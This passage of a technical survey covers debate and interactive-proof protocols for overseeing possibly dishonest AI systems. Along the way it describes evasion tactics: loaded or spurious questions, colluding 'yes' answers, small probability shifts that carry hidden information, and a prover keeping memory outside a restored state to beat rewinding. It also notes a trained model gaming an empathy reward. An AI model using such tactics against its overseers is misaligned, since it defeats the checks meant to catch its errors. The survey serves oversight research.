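4. Bob may abort the debate, which amounts to claiming that Alice's probability is wrong. If he doesn't, they go on to the next step.

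If Bob never aborts, the judge accepts the last bit as the verdict without consulting anyone. If he aborts, the debate ends and the judge asks many people the disputed question. Bob wins if the share who say yes differs from Alice's probability by at least a fixed tolerance, and Alice wins otherwise.

The random number in the second step stops either debater from choosing convenient events. Suppose the copies answer 0.7 and 0.6. The sum is 1.3, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.3. If Alice's probability is 0.75, the next bit is 1 because 0.3 is below 0.75. The result is truly random as long as one of the two numbers is and neither copy has seen the other's number, which is why the protocol needs separate copies for this step.

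Bob sees the bit before he decides whether to abort, but he gains nothing by aborting when he dislikes it, because the judge tests Alice's probability and not the bit. In the code that Irving (2023) posted for the protocol in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Bob instead accepts or rejects the probability before the random draw, which is a fixed part of the rules that neither debater controls.

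The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher writes a plan for Alice to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks and measured final exam results, and run the statistics. Alice follows the plan, giving her reasons at each step. Suppose she leaves out one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in it, and Bob challenges this claim by aborting the debate. Human raters then examine that study without having to read the rest of the review, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

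In another version of the protocol, Alice, rather than the researcher, writes the plan. She also justifies it, and the first part of the program checks each step of her justification.

### Why the answer must not depend on tiny differences

Nobody can estimate a probability exactly, so Alice's figures will be slightly wrong even if she is honest. In a computation with T steps, errors of about 1/T at each step could add up to a large error at the end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much small changes in the judgements can affect the final answer. Write M for the program, O for the source of human judgements and O′ for any other source. The program is K-Lipschitz if, for every question x,

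|P[M with O outputs 1] − P[M with O′ outputs 1]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any one question).

If every judgement's probability changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition with a survey in which each of 1,000 people has some probability of answering yes. One program picks a person at random and reports the answer. If each person's probability of saying yes rises from 0 to 0.1%, the probability that the program reports yes rises by the same amount, so K is about 1. Another program reports whether the number of people who say yes is odd. The same change raises its probability of reporting "odd" from 0 to about 43%, an increase more than 400 times as large as the change in each person's probability. For still smaller changes,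 the ratio approaches 1,000, so K is 1,000. They argue that a result this fragile is hardly worth computing, since a mistake about one person would reverse it.

Every program with T steps satisfies the condition if K is large enough, roughly in proportion to T. But the number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. It is most useful when K stays constant as the computation gets longer.

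### Twenty million opinions about one step

When K is constant, the number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the argument. It can still be enormous. The protocol sets d = 150K. After an abort, the judge collects

r = 192 × d² × ln(100)

answers, and the tolerance is 1/(4d). For K = 1, d is 150, so r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. The tolerance is 1/600, which is about 0.17 percentage points. In the caffeine example, Alice would win only if between 74.83% and 75.17% of nearly 20 million raters found the flaw. For the program that reports whether a count is odd, K is 1,000 and the number of answers would be about 20 trillion.

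The tolerance is this strict because the proof has to allow for several errors at once, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) detail in an earlier version of the paper. With K = 1, an honest Alice's estimate and the judge's sample should each be within 1/1,200 of the true probability. They then differ by less than 1/600, and she passes. An honest Bob makes his own estimate and aborts if it differs from Alice's by at least 1/300. If he aborts and his estimate is also within 1/1,200 of the true probability, Alice's must be wrong by at least 1/400, so the judge's sample will differ from hers by at least 1/600. Smaller errors may escape a challenge, but the Lipschitz condition keeps their combined effect on the final probability below 1/150.

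The sampling makes the honest debater more likely to win, but not certain to. If Alice's claim is true and she plays honestly, she wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If her claim is false and Bob plays honestly, she wins with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable, but the judge would need roughly 130 debates to be right 99% of the time.

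Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives a tighter bound here than the one in the proof and would reduce the 19.9 million answers to about 3.3 million. But people could also carry out the program themselves, answering each question once, so with the paper's constants and K = 1, a debate that ends in an abort saves human effort only if the program asks for more than about 20 million judgements. A practical version would have to use far fewer raters and accept a much looser check. With 100 raters and a true share of 75%, chance typically moves the result by about four percentage points, so the judge would catch only large misstatements.

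The tolerance also leaves Alice some freedom in what she reports. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that she can shift every probability by a little less than 1/(16d), or 1/2,400 when K = 1, with almost no effect on the verdict. Over many rounds, these shifts can carry information unrelated to the question. The proposed remedy is to let Bob also challenge Alice's average error over a series of recent rounds, which gives the judge more work.

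*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* gives a computer-checked proof of the central theorem in Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs. The formal proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of judgements each participant uses, but not the protocol's memory use. Its constants differ from those in the original paper.

### Who has to be honest, and what they have to find

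Both theorems guarantee only that an honest debater can win, so at least one of the two must play honestly. If Alice's record is false and Bob accepts it, the judge will accept it too after reading almost nothing. The zero-sum reward gives Bob a reason to object, but training still has to teach him to do so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that people judge disputed steps only during training. After that, users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob aborts, so his silence matters even more. Chen and colleagues study single-prover protocols for computations of this kind.

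Bob must also be able to find the faulty step. When the steps are purely logical, he can run the program himself and look for the first place where Alice's record differs from his. The 2026 theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, but in the 2024 protocols he needs to do only about as much work as the program itself. His task is harder when the steps depend on human judgement. With K = 1, he has to predict at every step what share of people would say yes, with an error of at most about a tenth of a percentage point. In the proof, he does this by simulating people's answers, about 80 million per step for a program with a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such accurate predictions may overestimate AI systems' abilities.

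The computation must also be short enough for the debaters to carry out. Li and colleagues consider arguments in which each claim rests on q subclaims, each of those rests on q more, and so on for d levels. Doubly-efficient debate reduces the judge's work to a single judgement, but the debaters still need time proportional to qᵈ because they have to work through every claim. With 99 subclaims per claim and five levels, the bottom level has about 9.5 billion claims. An AI system might reach its answer without working through them all, and Bob might then have no practical way to find a flaw in the argument.

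Finally, the protocol has no standard of truth beyond what people say. If most raters would wrongly call a study sound, an honest Alice has to predict their mistake, and the judge will count her prediction as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a debate could still reach the right answer when people are wrong about some of the questions.

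## Can a questioner who asserts no position be checked?

When Bob aborts a doubly-efficient debate, he commits himself to the claim that Alice has stated the wrong probability, and he loses if her figure is close enough. A participant who only asks questions takes no such risk. Suppose that in the debate about caffeine and learning, Bob asks Alice, "Why did you leave out the studies that found harm?" There may be no such studies. The question is neither true nor false, so the judge can't rule against Bob for making a false claim, but may still suspect that Alice is hiding something.

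Bob has misled the judge with a presupposition, an assumption built into the wording of a question. He could also waste the judge's attention on trivial points, or ask fifty sensible questions about every part of the review except the part that is wrong.

### Bad questions and missing questions

Readers can spot bad questions in a transcript. Anyone who reads Bob's can see that he took the harmful studies for granted, or that he asked the same thing in his last six questions. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes how developers trained an AI model to question simulated patients. They worried that it would collect rewards by asking repetitive but safe questions, so they read about 50 of its high-scoring consultations a day. Early in training, they found it repeating sympathetic remarks that raised its empathy score but contained little information.

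A reader can notice a missing question only by knowing what the questioner should have asked, and a judge who knew that would have little need for the debate. The questions Bob does ask can make the omission harder to notice, because each good answer from Alice makes her review look more thoroughly tested.

A questioner's habits might still show up over many debates. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a program that searches a list for a marked entry. Before each try, it picks one half of the list and then a random place in that half. If it picks one half slightly more often, every entry it returns is still correct, but someone who sees enough results can guess which half it picks more often. The paper is about defenders, but someone could presumably check a questioner in the same way, by comparing the topics it raised in a hundred debates with the topics it could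 have raised. This would reveal a tendency to avoid some subject, but it wouldn't identify the one missing question that mattered in a particular debate.

### Why not reward every contradiction?

The obvious approach is to reward a questioner for catching the defender in a contradiction. One reader of the 2020 rules by Barnes and colleagues proposed this for the version with teams of two. Bob, the questioner, picks an earlier round and asks a yes-or-no question about it. Alice, the defender, and her partner, who has seen the debate only up to that round, answer separately. Bob wins outright if their answers differ.

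The same reader pointed out a weakness in the proposal. Bob could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest people might easily disagree about the answer. The reader's examples were harder versions of the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it.

If Bob can keep asking, even a small chance of disagreement is enough. Suppose that copies of an honest defender give conflicting answers to 2% of obscure questions, and that each question is an independent try. The chance of at least one contradiction after n questions is

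1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 18% after ten questions, 64% after fifty and 87% after a hundred. Under the reader's rule, a defender that never lies would lose most debates against an opponent who asked fifty such questions.

A single contradiction is also weak evidence of dishonesty. If a dishonest defender contradicts itself on 10% of questions, fifty questions will expose at least one contradiction 99.5% of the time, compared with 64% for the honest defender. Counting contradictions is much more informative. A judge who required at least three contradictions in fifty questions would catch the dishonest defender about 89% of the time and wrongly condemn the honest one about 8% of the time.

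The judge can use the count only if it knows how many questions Bob asked. Under the 2020 rules, the judge reads only the answers that Bob quotes, so it might see one contradiction and never learn about the 49 consistent answers. An automatic tally of the questions would be an easy improvement, although it wouldn't show whether the contradiction mattered. Another reader expected that a debater caught in a contradiction would immediately argue that the point was irrelevant. An honest defender would say the same about an obscure question, so the judge would have to work out whether the point was in fact irrelevant.

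### Spurious challenges and answering "yes"

Limiting the number of questions causes other problems. If the rules allow only one challenge per game, a dishonest team might use it immediately so that the honest team can't. In the original team version, a challenge also lets the challenger's partner read the whole debate, and readers noticed that a team in trouble could challenge just to share information. One reader concluded that a spurious challenge should have almost no chance of winning.

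Defenders can cheat too. Alice and her partner could agree to answer "yes" to everything, so that their answers always match and Bob learns nothing. A reader suggested reversing the questions at random. Alice might be asked whether the animal she has in mind is a dog, while her partner is asked whether it is not a dog. If a separate coin toss decides each person's version, they get opposite versions half of the time, and two "yes" answers then contradict each other. Five questions would expose the habit about 97% of the time.

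Reversing a question works only if the question has a clear opposite, which limits what Bob can ask. It also fails if Alice and her partner can tell which version is reversed, because they can then agree to say "no" to that version. Bob may not need the reversal. Another commenter pointed out that Bob also uses the answers in his argument, so he can word a question so that "yes" helps him. For example, in a debate about counting prime numbers, he could ask whether the defender counted 5 twice.

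Yes-or-no questions are easier to evade, although they spare anyone from having to decide whether "dog" and "canine" are the same answer. Imagine a guessing game in which Alice claims to be thinking of a word but plans to pick one later that fits all her answers. If Bob can ask both her and her partner to name the word, she has to have written one in the notes her partner reads. If he can only ask whether there is a word, she can write in the notes that her partner should say "yes".

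### Making the questioner commit to something

A protocol can require a questioner to turn its question into a claim. Under the 2020 rules, for example, a debater wins by making an objection, which the judge can reject. An abort is also a claim, as is the probability the estimator must give in prover-estimator debate.

In each round of Barnes and Christiano's debates, a debater proposes several smaller questions and answers them itself, and the opponent may offer different answers. The judge then decides which answer is better, not whether a claim is true. Barnes and Christiano made this change because some claims have no clear truth value, such as "The King of France is bald", since France has no king.

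The same rule should help against loaded questions. If Bob asks why Alice left out the studies that found harm, he has to answer the question too. Alice can reply that no such studies exist, and Bob then has to name one or lose the point.

A questioner can also predict the defender's answer. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a system that reads a model's explanation and writes yes-or-no questions about it, each with the answer that would be consistent with the explanation. In one test, a Jewish person at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and a Sikh person is handing out flyers. When asked who is giving, the model picks the Sikh person, although it wrote in its explanation that the Jewish person is "giving items". One follow-up question is whether donating items implies giving them, and the expected answer is "yes". If the model answers "no", it contradicts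 its explanation.

Because each question comes with a prediction, people can grade both. In the best version of the system, 45% of attempts got full marks from at least two of three raters, and 30% failed to produce a question with an expected answer. Most of the rest were clear yes-or-no questions that could not reveal a contradiction. Wrong predictions were less of a problem. In the versions that used a language model only to write the questions, 30.5% of attempts got full marks, and only 3% lost the last mark because the expected answer was wrong. On average, the share with full marks fell from 37.5% when the system had to write one question to 21.7% when it had to write three, mainly because more attempts failed outright. These scores measure the quality of the questions, not how many contradictions they exposed.

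Turning the predictions into a reward is harder. If Bob earns points whenever his prediction is right, he can ask trivial questions, such as whether two plus two is four. If he earns points whenever the defender departs from the expected answer, he has a reason to ask obscure questions again. Villa and colleagues could avoid this problem because human raters judged whether each question was worth asking, but a judge who doesn't understand the subject of a debate may find that too difficult.

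Requiring questioners to assert a position also rules out some useful questions, such as "How did you get this figure?", which is most helpful when the questioner doesn't yet know what is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows clarifying questions like this because they may help a person decide what to check next, but the answers don't count as evidence for accepting the claim.

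### Charging for challenges

If there is no penalty for making objections, a losing debater has reason to make even objections that will probably fail. Barnes and colleagues noted that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection that has more than a 10% chance of success.

Barnes and Christiano's later rules therefore deduct a small part of a debater's score in exchange for another round. If neither debater accepts the deduction, the debate ends, and if both accept it, the protocol picks one of them at random to choose the topic. A researcher commenting on a forum post from May 2026, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, recommended the same deduction for debates in which critics save their best point for the final turn. The defender can then give up some of their score for a chance to reply.

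A charge also discourages good challenges. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study this problem with a model from the economics of law enforcement. One AI system answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for closer examination. The auditor earns c for catching a wrong answer, loses f for a false alarm, and pays a for every audit. If the answer is right with probability p, an audit is worth

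(1 − p)c − pf − a

on average, so the auditor gains from it only when p is less than (c − a)/(c + f).

Suppose that c is 10 and a is 1. With no fine for false alarms, the auditor gains from checking any answer that is less than 90% likely to be right. A fine of 10 lowers this threshold to 45%. The auditor then does better to stay silent about an answer whose chance of being right is between 45% and 50%, even though that answer is probably wrong.

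The auditor's incentive to check also depends on how well the other system behaves. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the system gains something from misbehaving, such as a reward for a persuasive but wrong answer. When the system behaves well, the auditor no longer gains from checking and stops, so the system can gain from misbehaving again. Under their assumptions, no fixed rewards produce a stable state where the system always behaves well and the auditor never has to check. They propose adjusting the rewards throughout training instead.

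Payments also require the questioner to have something at stake. An honest debater can win back what it has paid, but a questioner with no position can't, because it has no verdict to win. The protocol would have to pay it for each mistake it finds, which would give it a reason to report mistakes that don't exist.

### Questioning the questioner

The defender could cross-examine too. Barnes and colleagues told a reader that a debater's question means whatever a copy of the questioner, saved when it wrote the question, says it meant. This applies the rule for ambiguous claims to ambiguous questions. Alice could ask a copy of Bob whether his question assumes that some studies found harm. If the copy says "yes", she can attack the assumption. If it says "no", she can answer the question without accepting the assumption, and quote the copy if Bob later relies on that assumption.

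Sometimes the copy won't know what a question means. The reader had suggested a question like "Should I eat whatever you think I should eat tonight?" If asked whether this meant "Should I eat potatoes tonight?", the questioner couldn't say, because that depends on what the other debater thinks. Barnes and colleagues were fairly comfortable using saved copies to define questions that debaters write. They were less sure about the debate's main question, which comes from a person who may not have worked out exactly what it means.

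In their physics debates, Barnes and Christiano used a neutral "question-definer" for the main question. This person saw what the debaters asked about its wording, but not the debate. The question-definer knew about as much physics as the judge and could read similar problems, but not the answer to the one being debated. A neutral person could probably also rewrite loaded questions before the judge sees them, although this would take more human time.

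Alice's questions to the copy can also be loaded, so the protocol needs a limit on how far this can go. The method also does little about questions Bob fails to ask, because Alice has no reason to ask what he overlooked in her argument. The judge could ask a copy of Bob which parts he chose not to question and why, but if Bob is hiding something, the copy will probably hide it too.

### More questioners, or a final endorsement

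A second questioner can reveal questions that the first failed to ask. If Carol finds a flaw in a study and Bob never asked about it, the judge can see that he missed it. The protocol could reward each of them for finding flaws that the other overlooked. If each questioner misses a given flaw 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, three questioners will all miss it less than 3% of the time. But copies of one model may miss the same flaws, and the figure could then stay close to 30%.

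More questioners also cause more false alarms. If three of them each ask fifty obscure questions, the honest defender who contradicts itself on 2% of questions has a 95% chance of doing so at least once. David Africa, a former champion debater who commented on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, argued that extra roles need a good justification because they may make a protocol harder to analyse and weaken the benefits of self-play.

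In most existing formats, the debaters question each other. In American policy debate, each of the four speakers questions one opponent for three minutes and answers another's questions for three minutes. Barnes and Christiano tried having the honest debater explain while the dishonest one asked questions, and also tried the reverse. In both formats, the questioner is not neutral, because it has a case of its own that the opponent can attack.

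The questioner could also finish by saying whether it accepts the answer. In a simple example by Agarwal and colleagues, an auditor declares an answer correct by not flagging it as wrong. The person overseeing the training assigns a value of 1 to a correct, unflagged answer, 0.5 to a wrong answer that the auditor catches, −0.3 to a false alarm, and −1 to a wrong answer that the auditor misses. A questioner rewarded in this way would be penalized for accepting a wrong answer that its questions failed to expose.

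The overseer can penalise a missed error only after finding out about it. Tests can reveal errors in code, but for many other tasks someone would have to examine a random sample of the answers that the questioner endorsed. Even with these checks, if 90% of answers are right, a questioner that endorses all of them without reading any will be right 90% of the time. It would be better to ask the questioner for the probability that each answer is right and apply a proper scoring rule, so that it gains by telling strong answers from weak ones.

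The researcher who recommended payments in the forum discussion also noted that letting a debater concede makes little sense unless the concession earns a reward.

The table compares the remedies. Most of them work by giving the questioner a position or a stake in the result.

| Remedy | Effect on bad questions | Effect on missing questions | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a claim or a predicted answer | A false assumption can cost the questioner the point | None | Rules out open questions from a questioner who doesn't yet know what is wrong |
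| Charge for challenges | Discourages trivial and spurious ones | May make them more common, because silence is free | Deters challenges based on a reasonable suspicion |
| Reverse questions at random | None, but it catches defenders who always say "yes" | None | Works only for questions with a clear opposite |
| Question a copy of the questioner | Brings hidden assumptions into the open | Little, because the copy can hide what it left out | Takes extra time, and the new questions may be loaded too |
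| Add competing questioners | Each can point out the other's tricks | Helps if their blind spots differ | More computing and more false alarms |
| Require an endorsement | Little | Makes the questioner responsible for errors it didn't ask about | Someone must later find out whether the answer was right |

### Do only the answers matter?

In some cases a questioner needs no checking, because the judge rules on the answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of an AI model that draws up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before talking to the model, the organiser lists everything that must hold for this claim to be true. The organiser then picks requirements from the list at random and checks each one against the original records. If Lee is giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the times overlap however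 the question is worded.

A badly worded question does little harm here, because the answer depends on the records and each check takes only a moment. No requirement can go unchecked forever, since each has the same chance of being selected in every draw. The organiser can also choose some questions on a hunch, as long as a fixed share remains random.

True answers can still mislead when the questioner chooses the topics. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* considers a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A defender can choose to prove that it is with evidence that also suggests the owners neglected its maintenance. A questioner seems to have the same freedom. By asking only about late repairs and missed inspections, it could use true answers to convince the judge that the owners were neglectful, when the judge only had to decide whether the bridge was safe.

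Questions can also take up rounds needed for checking a claim. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, clarifying questions use up the person's limited number of rounds, and the person must reject any claim that hasn't gathered enough evidence by the end. One of the paper's examples allows 14 rounds and requires at least two passed checks. A hostile questioner who controlled the review could ask 13 clarifying questions and leave room for only one check, so even a true claim would be rejected. The questioner in the paper has no reason to do this, because the same person also makes the decision. But Barnes and colleagues worried that cross-examination might give dishonest debaters new ways to delay a debate or cause confusion.

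Each check that counts as evidence also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the AI model may give an inadequate answer or the person may make a mistake. In the same example, the paper's guarantee that a true claim will pass at least 80% of the time holds only if the review has 11 or fewer checks.

Coverage is the hardest condition to meet without a complete list of things to check. In Barnes and colleagues' debates, no rule makes the cross-examiner ask about the weakest part of the argument, but it has an incentive to do so because exposing the flaw wins the debate. The same reward also encourages unfair questions. A questioner with no position has less incentive to be unfair, but it also gains nothing by finding the flaw, so the protocol needs another way to get questions asked about it, such as choosing some of them at random.

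## Can the judge ask the questions without an opposing AI?

A judge who draws the questions at random doesn't have to trust or reward another questioner. Computer scientists have studied this arrangement since 1985 as interactive proofs. A verifier with no view about the answer puts questions to one powerful prover, which may lie, and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. A good protocol is complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It is also sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with small probability. A lying prover usually gets caught because it has to commit itself before it learns the questions.

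### Questions the prover can't foresee

Suppose the prover has to count how many ways of answering two yes-or-no questions, x and y, make "x or y" true. The right count is 3, but the prover says 4. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the formula x + y − xy equals 1 when at least one answer is yes and 0 otherwise. The formula also has a value when x and y are any other numbers, and the verifier exploits this.

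1. The prover gives a formula for the count at each value of x. The true formula is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To defend its total of 4, the prover has to give a false one, such as 2x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. The true formula gives 8 and the false one gives 15. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the lie would survive only if the verifier happened to pick the crossing point.
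3. The prover now has to defend 15 as the total when x is 7, so it gives a false formula for y, such as 7 + y.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 5. The prover's formula gives 12, but x + y − xy is 7 + 5 − 35 = −23, so the verifier rejects the claim.

If the verifier picks each number from a million possibilities, a lying prover has at most a two-in-a-million chance of escaping detection. With a hundred yes-or-no questions, nobody could list all the cases, but this method would take only a hundred rounds. The proof that one prover can convince a verifier of any correct answer to a problem in PSPACE extends this method.

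### Why human judgement breaks the method

In the last step, the verifier had to evaluate "x or y" at x = 7 and y = 5, which are neither yes nor no. It could do this because it had a formula. Now suppose a person is judging whether a rental contract is fair, where x means "the landlord may raise the rent" and y means "the tenant may leave early". The person can judge all four possible contracts but has no answer when x is 7 and y is 5.

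A result relativises if it still holds when all the participants can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Chen and colleagues report that researchers at AISI think any interactive proof meant to be relevant to AI safety must relativise. Debate meets this requirement because its judge consults the oracle only about real cases. The judge doesn't need random numbers to find the false claim because the opponent leads it there.

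Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can work for every oracle. An example shows why. Suppose a prover claims that none of the 10,000 clauses in a contract is unfair, when one is. A judge who reads 100 random clauses has only a 1% chance of finding the unfair one. An opponent who knows where it is can point to it, so the judge has to read only that clause.

### Answers that survive a few mistakes

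In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that one prover is enough for some computations that consult an oracle. Their main condition is that the computation be ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 people answer yes to a survey, and a program reports whether more than half did. Changing any 99 answers can't alter the result, so on this survey the program tolerates errors in up to 9.9% of the answers.

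The Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate also rules out fragile results. It limits the effect of slightly changing the probability of every answer, whereas robustness limits the effect of reversing a few answers.

Robustness makes spot checks effective. Suppose the prover claims a false output and supplies a list of all the oracle answers behind it. If the rest of the calculation is correct, more than a fraction ε of these answers must be wrong, because the true output would have survived fewer errors. A random check therefore misses with probability less than 1 − ε, and the probability that k independent checks all miss is less than

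(1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ e^(−εk),

where e is about 2.718. With k = 1/ε, this is at most 37%. If ε is 0.01, 100 checks catch the prover at least 63% of the time, 200 checks at least 86% and 459 checks at least 99%. These figures are the same for a list of ten thousand answers and a list of ten million.

Chen and colleagues think many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered human mistakes, but it may not make a task robust enough for the spot checks. If five people judge each of the 10,000 clauses, reversing just three of the 50,000 answers can still hide the only unfair clause. It is not yet known which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough.

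### Holding the prover to one list

Spot checks work only if the prover can't change the list after learning which entries the verifier will check. The verifier must also make sure the list contains the right questions. Otherwise, the prover could replace a difficult question with an easy one and answer that correctly.

One of Chen and colleagues' protocols solves both problems with cryptography.

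1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, called a hash. Finding a second list with the same fingerprint should be practically impossible.
3. Using a cryptographic method from 1992, it proves that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint, contains the questions the program would ask and leads to the claimed output.
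4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier checks them against the fingerprint and puts the same questions to the oracle.

If ε is 0.01, the verifier needs 200 answers from the oracle, and these checks miss a false claim at most about 14% of the time. Repeating the protocol lowers this error rate.

The paper has four protocols in all. The table leaves out constants and slowly growing factors.

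| Type of computation | Oracle answers checked | Rounds | Limit on a cheating prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with no question depending on an earlier answer | 1/ε | Grow with the depth of the computation | None |
| Robust, with questions in d stages that depend on earlier answers | d/ε | Grow with d times the depth | None |
| Robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | A fixed number | Can't break the cryptography |
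| Any computation whose oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Grow with the logarithm of the input's length | Can't break the cryptography |

The first two protocols reduce the number of human judgements needed but leave the verifier with a lot of other work. Part of its running time grows with the product of ε, the number of oracle answers and the depth of the computation. For a million answers and an ε of 0.01, that product is 10,000 times the depth. A computer program would have to act as the verifier, with people acting only as the oracle.

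The last protocol needs only one oracle answer because it uses polynomials again. If the oracle is a formula of low degree, it can be evaluated at any number, and a single lie changes the prover's polynomial at almost every point, so checking one random point nearly always exposes the lie. Programmers have a standard method for converting a database into such a formula, but nobody has one for human judgement.

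### Rewinding the prover

The cryptographic protocols are safe only if the prover can't break the cryptography. Guan and colleagues see this as a risk because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions, which are under increasing scrutiny from AI. They point to AI-discovered results from October 2026 that are still under review. If correct, these results would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems, and lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

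In the same month, Guan and colleagues published a protocol that holds the prover to its list without cryptography. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks a question, then restores that state before asking the next one. Because the restored state contains no record of the other questions, the prover's answers amount to a table filled in beforehand. Debaters can question earlier copies of their opponent in the same way, but this verifier isn't arguing for a side.

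The full protocol works as follows.

1. The prover runs the computation and records every intermediate result and oracle answer. It encodes the record in such a way that any two different records would differ in a large share of their symbols.
2. The verifier reads a few symbols to check that the record follows the program and ends in the claimed output. Before asking for each symbol, it rewinds the prover to the moment just after it fixed the record.
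3. The verifier picks about 1.8/ε oracle answers at random, recovers them from the record along with their questions, and puts those questions to the oracle.

An honest prover always passes, while a cheating prover passes with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power. If ε is 0.01, step 3 takes 180 oracle answers. Thirteen separate runs require 2,340 answers and reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million. The verifier reads the program once in advance. After that, its work depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, not on the length of the computation.

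This is far fewer than the nearly 20 million answers that doubly-efficient debate can require. But doubly-efficient debate allows people to disagree, and the judge has to estimate what share of them would say yes. Chen et al. and Guan et al. assume that the oracle has one fixed answer to every question. To use their methods when people disagree, someone has to settle on an official answer first, perhaps by polling a panel, and each poll may take many human judgements.

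Theorists have long obtained a similar effect from two provers that can't communicate. The verifier questions the first, then repeats one of those questions, chosen at random, to the second and compares the two answers. This check is much weaker than rewinding. When Guan and colleagues convert a rewinding protocol that asks 100 questions and has an error of 1/3 into a two-prover protocol, the guaranteed limit on the error rises to 99.3%, because the verifier checks only one of the 100 answers against the second prover.

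### The digit experiment, repeated at scale

Guan and colleagues tested the efficiency of their protocol using the judge from Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, the small neural network that receives only six bright pixels. This network served as the oracle. Its input was six random pixels from an image and a candidate digit, and its output was whether it would classify the image as that digit. A program ran the oracle on many random sets of pixels and reported whether most of the outputs were yes. The prover had to convince the verifier that the program's result was correct.

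The researchers ran the protocol on 50 images and increased the number of pixel sets from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). They set the chance of accepting a false claim at less than one in a trillion. The verifier consulted the oracle a median of about 76 times, and between 74 and 80 times at every size. This number hardly changed because the programs were about equally robust at every size. The median program could tolerate errors in about 31% of the answers, so each check had at least a 31% chance of exposing a false claim. The chance that all 76 checks would miss it is therefore at most 0.69⁷⁶, which is less than one in a trillion.

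At the largest size, the verifier consulted the oracle 840,000 times less often than the program did and took about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the program. Each oracle answer was a quick table lookup, so the verifier would save more time with a slower oracle, such as a large model or a person.

The experiment shows that the protocol uses the predicted amount of resources, but it was an easy test. For a majority vote, the verifier could have sampled about 76 answers itself and estimated the result without any prover. Guan and colleagues say that the protocol is needed when a program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and theirs did neither. They also selected images on which the vote was robust. All the reported runs used honest provers, so they didn't test the protection against cheating, which is supported only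 by the mathematical proof.

### What the prover must not remember

The proof fails if a cheating prover can store information outside the state that the verifier restores. An AI agent could write its answers to a file or send them to another system, then look them up after each restore and adjust its next answer to fit. The verifier has to restore or block every such channel. The saved state must also include the source of the prover's random choices, so that the same question always gets the same answer. The paper ignores the resources needed for saving and restoring, although restoring a real model means copying its state, and the protocol does this before every question.

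Debate depends on different assumptions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the guarantee for doubly-efficient debate requires a computation that breaks down into steps people can judge. The table compares this form of debate with the two single-prover methods.

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Proofs without rewinding | Proofs with rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must any AI be honest? | Yes, one of the two debaters | No | No |
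| What must the task be like? | People can judge each step, and tiny changes in their judgements barely affect the answer | The answer survives a fraction ε of wrong judgements, or the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | The answer survives a fraction ε of wrong judgements |
| What must a cheating AI be unable to do? | Hide a false step from its opponent | Break the cryptography, in two of the four protocols | Keep any memory outside the restored state |
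| Who supplies the procedure? | A person or the defender | The verifier must have it | The verifier must have it |
| Can the method find a single decisive error? | Yes, if the opponent can find it | Only by luck in the robust protocols | Only by luck |

The fourth row excludes many of the tasks for which people want scalable oversight. Both single-prover methods check that the prover correctly followed a known procedure, so an engineer who can't write down a procedure for reviewing a pull request can't use them to check the review. Chen and colleagues list tasks that people don't know how to do as one of their open problems.

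### A person questioning one language model

In these proofs, people's answers define what is correct, and a program is the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, instead makes the person the verifier and allows for human mistakes. Its claims are true or false whatever the person thinks. For example, an organiser might check whether a conference schedule has conflicts.

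The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose that a false claim would pass a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and that the person performs each check correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

p = 1 − c(1 − q).

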